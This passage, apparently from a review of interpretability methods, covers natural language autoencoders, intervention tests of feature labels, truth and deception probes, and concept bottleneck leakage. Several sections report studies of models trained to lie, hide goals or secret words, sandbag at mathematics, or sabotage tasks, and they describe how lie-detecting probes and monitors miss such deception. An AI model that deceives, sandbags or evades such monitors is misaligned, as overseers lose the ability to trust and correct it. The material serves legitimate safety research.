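where $h$ is the original list of activations, $z$ is the text and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt list. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Researchers usually compare $\mathcal{L}$ with $\mathcal{L}_0$, the error that would result from guessing the average activations every time. The share of $\mathcal{L}_0$ that the NLA removes is its fraction of variance explained (FVE):

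$$\text{FVE} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_0-\mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_0} .$$

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1. The NLAs that Anthropic trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

No term in $\mathcal{L}$ requires the text to be true, or even to be in English. The readable style comes from an earlier training stage, in which both models learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each token. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. In early experiments without the earlier stage, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

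Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no score based on rebuilding can detect a consistent change in what words mean. Suppose we make the verbalizer write "mouse" wherever it would have written "rabbit", and the reverse, and make the reconstructor undo the swap before it reads. If $V(h)$ is the original text and $\sigma$ the swap, then

$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h)) .$$

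The rebuilt activations and the FVE are the same as before, but a person now reads about a mouse when the text should mention a rabbit. Successful rebuilding therefore shows that the text carries enough information to pick out the activations, but not that the text is true in its ordinary meaning. The proof shows only that this can happen, so the text's accuracy and FVE could still rise together in the NLAs that people actually train.

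### How often the texts are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such private codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the texts seem to convey information mostly through their ordinary meaning. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) did find codes in small artificial experiments where the true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording that a separately trained reconstructor couldn't use.

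In the NLAs that people use, the more common problem is that the text gets the subject right and the details wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the source says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text correctly describes a sentence about somebody's real name, but gives that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

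Lek and colleagues tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' texts. Yet a language model that read only an NLA's text picked the real continuation of the source from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The invented names in the NLAs' texts are clearly false, but other unsupported claims may not be, since they may be about what the open model predicts will come next.

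False details can survive training because the reconstructor hardly uses them. Dingeto changed specific claims one at a time in texts from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes noticeably affected the rebuilt activations. The true share is probably higher, because a related check recovered a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) asked Claude to write nonsense about each source text and used these false descriptions for the first stage of training an NLA. They then compared the result with an ordinary NLA for the same Qwen model.

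| First-stage descriptions | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberate nonsense | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs rebuilt the activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. This may be partly because Claude's nonsense usually still quoted the last words of the source correctly, and an NLA relies heavily on those words. Training did remove useless material. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every description, the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 steps.

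Results from small models may overstate the problem. Zhang and Turner report that in Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about general themes were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas it rose in both studies of smaller models.

Lek and colleagues found that rebuilding can also fail to reward true information. For example, an activation might be equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A text that correctly narrows the choice to east or west leaves two opposite directions that average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations, and ruling out north and south then helps it remove the noise. In three models, this kept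 much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, though it still doesn't check whether the text is true.

### Whether the texts explain anything

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) separate the part of a text that identifies an activation from the part that explains what it does. In their invented example, a text describes a state that fires on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the words alone. If so, deleting the remark about bad news does not change the score. Replacing it with a false remark, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt activations.

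Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already reported some evidence that a claim's truth affects reconstruction. Deleting a single claim raised the reconstruction error more for true claims than for false ones, and more for false claims on the right subject than for unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that closeness to the subject alone would produce the same order. They also note that all the deleted claims concerned the source text, so the test doesn't show whether claims about the model's reasoning are true.

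Editing the texts gives stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the NLA's text mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the text to mention a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". In another case, Claude often gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one, because its instructions included a reward for even numbers. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's text made Claude give odd numbers more often.

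Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited states affect what the model does. But they argue that the second experiment would have the same result whether the state was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers. That is a fair objection to the word "belief", but it has less force against the rhyme, where the text only had to name the word the model was preparing.

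The two sides agree on more than the title suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the texts for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and checking any hypothesis by other means. In one such check, after the texts suggested that an early version of Claude mistook an English-speaking user for a Russian, the researchers found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

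Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are hardest to find where auditors most want to use NLAs, such as in searching for hidden aims that nobody can observe. They ask researchers to test a sample of explanations by changing the model's activations, to report the identifying and explaining parts separately, and to treat the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for the rest. The last request needs more support, because claims that are harder to check aren't necessarily wrong more often.

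### Telling a true account from a false one

The developers don't seem to have replied to Šekrst and Geld, but Denamganaï's experiments, from the same month, are directly relevant to the dispute. A language model wrote short, true accounts of about 95 conversations, then wrote as many as eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. A judge read the NLA's text for the conversation and tried to identify the true account.

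The score $A$ is the share of false versions that the true account beats, with ties counting half. False versions can sometimes be recognised without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with the NLA's text from a different conversation to get a baseline $A_0$, and reported

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0} .$$

With a baseline of 0.56 and a score of 0.615, the gain is about 12%. The judge gained roughly that much for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. A judge who read the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%, so the task was solvable. When the false versions were accounts of other conversations, the gains for Qwen were 58% to 74%. The texts were therefore much more useful for identifying which conversation the model had read than for identifying which statements about it were true.

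Denamganaï also tested whether the NLA's texts would reveal a fact about the model's own processing, namely that a hint in a multiple-choice question had caused its answer. The texts never mentioned the hint, although a probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to known cases, could detect when it had caused the answer. Both experiments used small models and read the activations at a single token, so larger NLAs, or texts from several tokens, might do better.

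Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used models trained to conceal a secret word, and gave an NLA the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model. For most of the models, the NLA's texts revealed the word. The researchers knew the secret words, so they could confirm that these texts were correct in their ordinary meaning. However, naming one hidden word is much simpler than explaining why a model acted as it did.

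## Testing whether changing a feature has the effect its label implies

A detection score measures how well a label predicts which texts activate a feature, not what the feature does to the model's output. But people often use labels to choose which features to change. For example, someone who wants a more polite model may turn up a feature labelled "politeness". To find out whether the label supports that use, a tester has to change the feature while the model runs and observe the output.

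### Three claims in one label

Lamsiyah and colleagues use sentiment to separate three things that a label can mean. Suppose a feature has the label "positive sentiment", and the model has to decide whether film reviews are favorable. The label could mean that:

- the feature fires on favorable reviews and not on others (detection)
- turning the feature up makes the model's output more favorable (control)
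- the model relies on this feature when it judges a review (use).

A label can be right about what a feature detects, what changing it does, or how the model uses it, and still be wrong about the other two. A feature may fire on every favorable review even though no later part of the model uses it. Turning up another feature may make the model praise everything, even if that feature plays no part when the model judges a review without intervention. Recorded text can test only detection. Use is the hardest to establish because it concerns what the model does when nobody intervenes.

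### Ablation, steering and swapping

Testers mostly change features in three ways. Ablation sets a feature to zero, steering turns it up, and swapping gives it the value it had on a different input. One formula covers them all. If $x$ is the list of activations for a token, $z_i$ the feature's strength there, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $z_i'$ the new strength, the edited activations are

$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i .$$

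| Test | New strength $z_i'$ | What the tester looks for | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | The output loses what the label names | Remove another feature, or a random direction, of the same size at the same token |
| Steering | Higher than normal | The output gains what the label names | Add a random direction of the same length |
| Swapping | The value from another input | The output becomes the one that fits the other input | Swap the same number of randomly chosen features |

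The controls are necessary because almost any large change to a model's activations changes what it writes. Suppose steering raises the share of favorable outputs from 50% to 70%, but a random direction of equal length raises it to 65%. Then only five of the 20 percentage points are specific to the feature. Testers should also measure abilities that the label doesn't mention. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering SAE features improved the intended safety behavior but made unrelated abilities worse.

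The formula starts from the original activations $x$ rather than the SAE's approximate copy $\hat{x}$, so leaving $z_i$ unchanged gives back exactly $x$. Putting an edited copy into the model would also remove everything the copy leaves out, and that loss alone may change the output.

### Labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues tested the neuron labels from Bills and colleagues both on text and by intervention. The 300 neurons in the text test came from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, about the top 0.6%. The labels had an F1 of 0.56, which combines the sensitivity of 0.64 and precision of 0.50 given earlier, while labels assigned at random scored zero. Within this group, a higher simulation score didn't mean a better label, as the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1.

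Part of the reason is that the simulation score used only ten passages per neuron, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Random passages, like random negatives in a detection test, rarely show that a label is too broad.

Some of the errors had a pattern. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" also fired for words describing large changes, such as "drastic" and "enormous". The "days of the week" neuron seemed to depend on the word "on". It missed weekdays that didn't follow "on", and it fired for "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on".

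For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues used swapping. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a set of neurons carries the year, then giving them their values from this prompt while the model processes "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The test went as follows:

1. Choose a common concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and a task that depends on it. The model has to answer correctly for every input in the test.
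2. Rank the neurons by how well the concept's label scored for them, and take the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on.
3. Swap the values of those neurons between 256 random pairs of inputs.
4. Record how often the answer becomes the one that fits the other input.
5. Repeat with randomly chosen neurons, and with neurons whose activations on the test inputs followed the concept most closely.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did no better than the random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than chance, but still far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. The layers did contain the relevant information. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer, but the labels didn't pick out those neurons.

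Using these labels to choose which neurons to edit would have worked no better than choosing at random. The result is weaker evidence about any single label, because the test swapped neurons in groups. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer, so swapping a neuron by itself might have had no effect even if its label were perfect. They suggest that single neurons may be the wrong unit to study, which is also why many researchers moved to SAE features.

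### Labels written from a feature's effect

A label written from activating texts may fail an intervention test because nobody looked at the feature's effect when writing it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used two methods to write labels from a feature's effect on the model's output. The method that needs less compute multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A language model then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method turns the feature up on 32 random snippets of text and uses the tokens whose scores change most.

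One feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and turning it up promotes the idea of war. Together, these two observations suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", though neither explains it well alone.

To test a label, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and had it continue each one with the feature turned up to each of four strengths. They did the same with two random features, adjusting the strengths so that all three features disturbed the model's predictions equally. GPT-4o mini then read the label and the three sets of texts and chose which set matched the label, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

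Labels written from effects usually did better on this test, while labels written from activating texts usually did better at predicting triggers. The gaps sometimes reached 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. Even so, success on the steering test reached only about 66% for SAEs trained on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) and 45% to 50% for features in the feed-forward layers. The test is also lenient, like a detection test with random negatives. A label such as "conflict" would probably pass for the war feature, because two random features are unlikely to produce text about conflict.

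Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features.

| How the two labels related | Share |
|---|---|
| They were similar | 41% |
| They described different aspects that made sense together | 23% |
| The output label was a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| They had no clear relation | 13% |

The comparison covered only labels that had passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower among features in general.

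Output labels also miss some effects, because they come from lists of tokens. For example, a feature that tracks a word's position in the sentence may have a definite effect that no list of tokens can describe.

### How many features promote particular words

A label can describe a feature's output only if the words the feature promotes have something in common. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimated how many features promote a coherent set of words, using only the weights of the SAE and the model. A feature qualified if the ten tokens it promoted most had similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One qualifying feature promotes "freezing", "chilled", "refrigeration" and similar words.

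On average across layers, 24% of features qualified in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B. The measurements have no natural break between coherent and incoherent features, so Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one layer. With looser or stricter cut-offs (the 25th or 75th percentile), the shares ranged from 50% down to 7%. The spelling requirement also makes it harder for features to qualify if they promote a topic through words with dissimilar spellings.

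The differences between layers were more stable. In Llama, almost no features in the earliest layers qualified, but more than half did in the last layer. In the two Gemma models, the share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle ones and rose again towards the end. So in all three models, an output label is more likely to make sense for a feature in the last layers than for one in the middle.

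Liu and Deng then ablated up to 100 qualifying features in each of 16 layers and measured the change in the score of the token that each feature promoted most. The median change per layer was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for control features. The controls fired at the same token and had decoder directions of similar length, but they weren't matched for how strongly they fired. Because Liu and Deng ablated each qualifying feature where it was most active, some of the difference may come from those ablations making a larger change to the model's activations.

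This suggests that many features would be hard to label by the words they promote, though none of it tested the wording of existing labels. Some of these features act through attention, the mechanism by which a model looks up information from earlier tokens. Removing features identified from the model's weights as important for attention changed the attention pattern many times more than removing control features did. A feature can therefore have a large effect even if its output words can't be summed up in a label.

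### Whether discovery scores predict effects

Researchers often find features for a behavior by ranking them on how strongly their activations are associated with it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether such rankings predict the effect of changing the features. Gemma 2 9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed that figure. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%, although the edit was a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

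They also give a simple example of how the mismatch can arise. Suppose two numbers in the model always rise and fall together, but the output depends only on the second. The first number will look like a perfect predictor in a score computed from recorded activations, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. More recorded text won't help, because the two numbers always move together in it.

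The model's gradient can separate them. It measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, and researchers can compute it for a whole prompt in one pass. Multiplying the planned edit by the gradient gives a predicted effect:

$$\text{predicted effect} = (x'-x)\cdot\nabla F(x),$$

where $F$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "Turkish". Across four models, among ablations that had any effect, this predicted the direction correctly 91% to 97% of the time. Predictions from a linear probe fitted to recorded activations were right 17% to 35% of the time.

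The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because it read only the last token of each prompt. It predicted no change for features that fired only earlier, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The gradient is limited too, because it describes small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their highest recorded activation, its predictions were off by more than half for most features. The gradient is useful for choosing which features to test, but a tester still has to run the intervention at the strength that matters.

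The experiment tested numerical scores rather than labels written in words. But a label based on activating texts relies on the same kind of evidence, so it has the same limitation.

### A "happy" feature in the score for "guilty"

Even when a feature contributes to an output, its label may not help explain that output. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on the rows of a model's output matrix instead of on its activations. It then split a token's score into contributions from individual features, plus a shared offset and a remainder. Each feature's label summarizes the tokens whose rows use it most.

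In one example, Qwen3.5-2B is given the text "After reviewing the evidence, the jury found the defendant". A feature whose top tokens are "happy" and "happily" adds a small amount to the score for "guilty". The label fits the feature's top tokens, but it doesn't explain this effect. The feature may raise the score because "guilty" also names a feeling, though He et al. didn't test this.

One author audited 99 labels from the paper's figures. He judged 85 readable, but only 66 both named something relevant to the prediction and belonged to features that pushed the score in the appropriate direction. These counts are rough because one person made the judgments and he knew the intended interpretation. Still, the audit shows how a reader could check a label's wording and then wrongly assume that the label explains the prediction.

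Removing features' directions from the final activations mostly confirmed their calculated contributions. In six models, these contributions closely matched the measured drops in score ($r^2$ of 0.83 to 0.93), while those of random features hardly did. But this edit affected only the final scoring step, so it can't show how the model came to favor "guilty" in earlier layers.

### When the expected effect does not appear

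An intervention can fail even when the feature's label is right, for example because the model has a backup. Suppose two features both carry the information that a review is favorable, and the model needs only one of them. Ablating either feature alone leaves the model's verdict unchanged, but ablating both changes it. A tester who ablates only one at a time will wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

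The steering may also be too weak to have any effect, or so strong that it ruins the text before the expected effect appears. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) cites earlier work that found a "sweet spot" for steering, outside which the model's abilities declined.

The measured effect of changing a feature also depends on the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare results from an experiment that amplified a group of sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B. This raised the model's F1 at classifying reviews from 45 to 82 with one prompt, but only from 86 to 89 with another. Someone who tried only the second prompt might have concluded that the features had little effect.

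Finally, the feature may detect the concept without affecting the output. "Positive sentiment" then still correctly describes when the feature fires, and the feature may work well for monitoring. The failed test is evidence only against the claims about control and use. This seems to be common. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* also cites a finding by Arad and colleagues that features that score highly on the input side rarely score highly on the output side.

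A failure to produce the expected effect is more informative when the tester has tried more strengths, prompts and groups of features. If none of them produces the effect, it becomes hard to defend the claim that the feature controls what its label describes.

### When the expected effect appears for another reason

An intervention that works on a few prompts may not work on others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites studies in which the effect of steering varied between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of the intended one.

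Even a reliable effect doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a small example, based on a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues. Imagine a model whose activations are just three numbers and whose output is the sum of the last two. Let input A be a favorable review and input B an unfavorable one:

$$x_A = (2, 0, 1), \qquad x_B = (0, 0, 0).$$

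The output is 1 for A and 0 for B only because their third numbers differ. The first number also differs between the reviews, but it does not affect the output. The second number could affect the output, but it is zero for both.

Now take a feature with the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. It is active on A and not on B, so it detects favorable reviews. Swapping its value from A into B gives

$$x_B' = (1, 1, 0),$$

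and the output for B rises to 1, exactly as the label "positive sentiment" would lead us to expect. But the third number, which normally decides the output, is still zero. The swap took information from the first number, which the model ignores, and wrote it into the second, which it doesn't normally use.

Moving only the first or only the second of the three numbers from A to B leaves the output at 0, while moving only the third raises it to 1. The label "positive sentiment" is therefore correct for detecting favorable reviews or controlling the output, but wrong as a description of how the model computes it.

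## Checking units that were trained to match a name

Researchers name an SAE feature after it has been trained, but they can also start with a name, such as "deception" or "blue wings", collect examples with and without that property, and train a unit to tell them apart. A simple classifier trained this way on a model's activations is called a probe. A concept bottleneck model predicts a whole list of named concepts and then makes its decision from those predictions alone. A reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score responses, can also have separately named parts.

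A unit trained to match a name is easier to check in one respect, because the examples define what the name should cover. A tester can hold some of them back and count the unit's false positives and false negatives. But if another property always accompanies the named one in the examples, the unit can learn that property instead and still get a perfect score.

### A "truth" probe that detects the expected answer

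A linear probe computes

$$s = w\cdot x + b ,$$

where $x$ is the list of activations for a token. This is nearly the same formula as for an SAE feature, except that training chooses $w$ and $b$ to make $s$ high on examples with the named property and low on the others. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random example with the property than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round gets 0.

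*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game to show how a probe can get the wrong name. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report that value if an ally asks and the other value if a rival asks.

| Who asks | Secret value | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time, then trained a "truth" probe on conversations with the ally only. In those conversations the secret value and the expected answer are always equal, so a probe for one has exactly the same training data as a probe for the other. On conversations with the rival, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value, which means 0.994 for the expected answer. Someone who trusted its name could have concluded that the model no longer represented the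 truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. (This second probe also had about twice as many examples, and it may simply have read a copy of the value stated in the prompt.)

Training on the ally conversations doesn't determine which property a probe learns. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were perfect on held-out ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. Testing on more ally conversations would not have revealed the difference.

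### Random answers and negated statements

A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself, even if the model has not computed the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probes again on these labels. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words.

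| Probe | Accuracy on real parts of speech | Accuracy on random ones | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe did hardly any better on the real task, but it could memorise nearly any list of answers, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The control is imperfect because accuracy on random answers also depends on the language model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell sharply when the model was untrained.

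Researchers still use such controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the correct answers among states at the same position in the text to check that its probes weren't just recognising the position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than that of the shuffled ones by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. But this kind of control would not have shown that Jayabahu's probe was misnamed. The model does represent the expected answer, so a probe that reads it can be highly selective and still have the wrong name.

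Negated sentences can reveal a more specific mistake. A probe trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" might learn whether the two places are associated rather than whether the sentence is true. Such a probe would get "Paris is not in France" wrong, because the sentence names the same places as "Paris is in France" but is false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used such tests on two early methods for reading a model's beliefs and reported that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways".

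Later researchers added negated statements to the training data, which removes that coincidence but leaves others. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of one such truth probe and seven other probes from earlier work. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to put its answer in square brackets. Each probe then scores "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the two versions of the truth probe had AUROCs of 0.07 and 0.11, so they almost always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the correct one that broke it. Six of the other seven probes had AUROCs below 0.4. The seventh had an AUROC of 0.96, but only because it tends to rank answers backwards, and its AUROC on a different test was 0.00.

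von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included questions where the instructions demand a false answer. It scored 1.00 on the bracket test, which is unsurprising because they had designed the data for that purpose. Its result on a separate test is better evidence. The model played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and the probe had to rank true answers above the character's false ones. The new probe scored 0.98, compared with 0.33 to 0.90 for the earlier ones. Yet on another model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes passed every test for a known coincidence and scored only 0.17 on the characters. Some other coincidence, which nobody has identified, must be responsible.

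### Moving a deception probe to a new setting

The most general control is to test a probe on examples from a different source, where the accidental properties are likely to differ. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played scenarios and tested it on three other datasets.

| Test data | AUROC after training on role-play | AUROC after training on the same kind of data |
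|---|---|---|
| Confirming or denying insider trading when asked | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Reporting on an insider trade | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The right-hand column shows that the activations contained enough information to separate the examples. The probe trained on role-play had relied partly on things specific to role-play.

A probe can work on new data without detecting what its name says, if the new data shares an accidental property with its training data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. A stricter test would change the template as well as the topic.

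Published results for deception probes depend heavily on the kind of lie. A 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a problem in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

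They then compared lies that a prompt had asked for with lies that a model had learned in training. To produce the trained lies, they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. To check that these models were lying, they discarded responses in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, which suggests that part of the loss came from thresholds that no longer suited the data.

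A probe with a high AUROC can still catch few cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 19% when the threshold allowed 1%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes lie detectors with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on a mixture of two kinds of deceptive response. At the threshold in use, they flagged only 9% and 2% of the lies that models told spontaneously. The paper notes that these lies were subtle, but an overseer might most want to catch subtle lies.

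### A narrower name and more varied examples

Nobody has a reliable collection of examples of deception to train on. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model playing a liar may only be following instructions, and that a prompt can change what a model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. Deception also differs from lying. Berger (2026) shows in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

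In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) responded by choosing a narrower name. Their probes are meant to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. The narrower definition made examples easier to verify, because most of the training conversations contain the fact that the model goes on to contradict. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, and the probes kept improving as they added more.

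The resulting probes did well on data quite unlike their training data. In simulated office and coding tasks where some agents had secret instructions, the best probe identified the sabotaging steps with an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the best monitor that read only the agent's actions (0.977). The steps counted as innocent included earlier steps by the same agents, which makes it harder for a probe to score well just by detecting secret instructions.

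Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that secretly underperforms at mathematics. They argue that this last model doesn't know about its goal when asked, so its denial isn't a lie. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which is reasonable evidence for their explanation. But the explanation shows how hard it is to refute a name that refers to beliefs, since a missed lie can always be explained as a sincere mistake. The probes did no better on these eight models than a much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it told the truth; the median AUROC was about 0.91 for both.

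These results weaken the case that deception probes always learn something superficial, but they don't show which coincidences remain in the 28 kinds of conversation.

### Extra information in a "wing colour" score

A concept bottleneck model for birds might estimate from a photo whether the bird has features such as blue wings or a hooked beak, then predict the species from those estimates. The design should let people see the reasons for a decision and correct a wrong estimate. It works only if the estimates contain no information beyond the named concepts. Researchers call such extra information leakage.

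Suppose there are four equally common species. A and B have blue wings, and C and D have brown ones. The only concept is "blue wings", and the model gives these scores:

| Species | Blue wings? | Score for "blue wings" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.97 |
| B | Yes | 0.91 |
| C | No | 0.08 |
| D | No | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the concept is right for every bird. Wing colour alone narrows the species to two, so the second stage should be right half the time. But it can be right every time by using the decimals to tell A from B and C from D. Someone reading the explanation would think the model recognised species A by its blue wings.

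Corrections also stop working properly. If a shadow makes the "blue wings" score too low for a bird of species B, a person might set it to 1. The bird does have blue wings, but 1 is closer to the usual score for species A, so the model may now give the wrong species.

Training can encourage this when both stages learn together, because moving B's score from 0.97 to 0.91 barely affects the penalty for concept errors but greatly reduces the penalty for naming the wrong species.

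*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits two 2021 papers, by Margeloiu and colleagues and by Mahinpei and colleagues, with showing that the learned scores carry information from outside the named concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues also found that a concept's score could depend on unrelated parts of the image. One remedy, proposed in 2022, is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on.

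### Measuring the leak

A common measure, from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), compares how much the score reveals about the species with how much the true concept reveals:

$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c};y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $y$ is the species, $c$ the true concept and $\hat{c}$ the model's score. $H(y)$ is the number of bits needed to identify the species, and $I$ is the number of bits that the score or the concept supplies. With four species, $H(y)$ is 2. The true wing colour supplies 1 bit and the score supplies 2, so the leakage is $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$.

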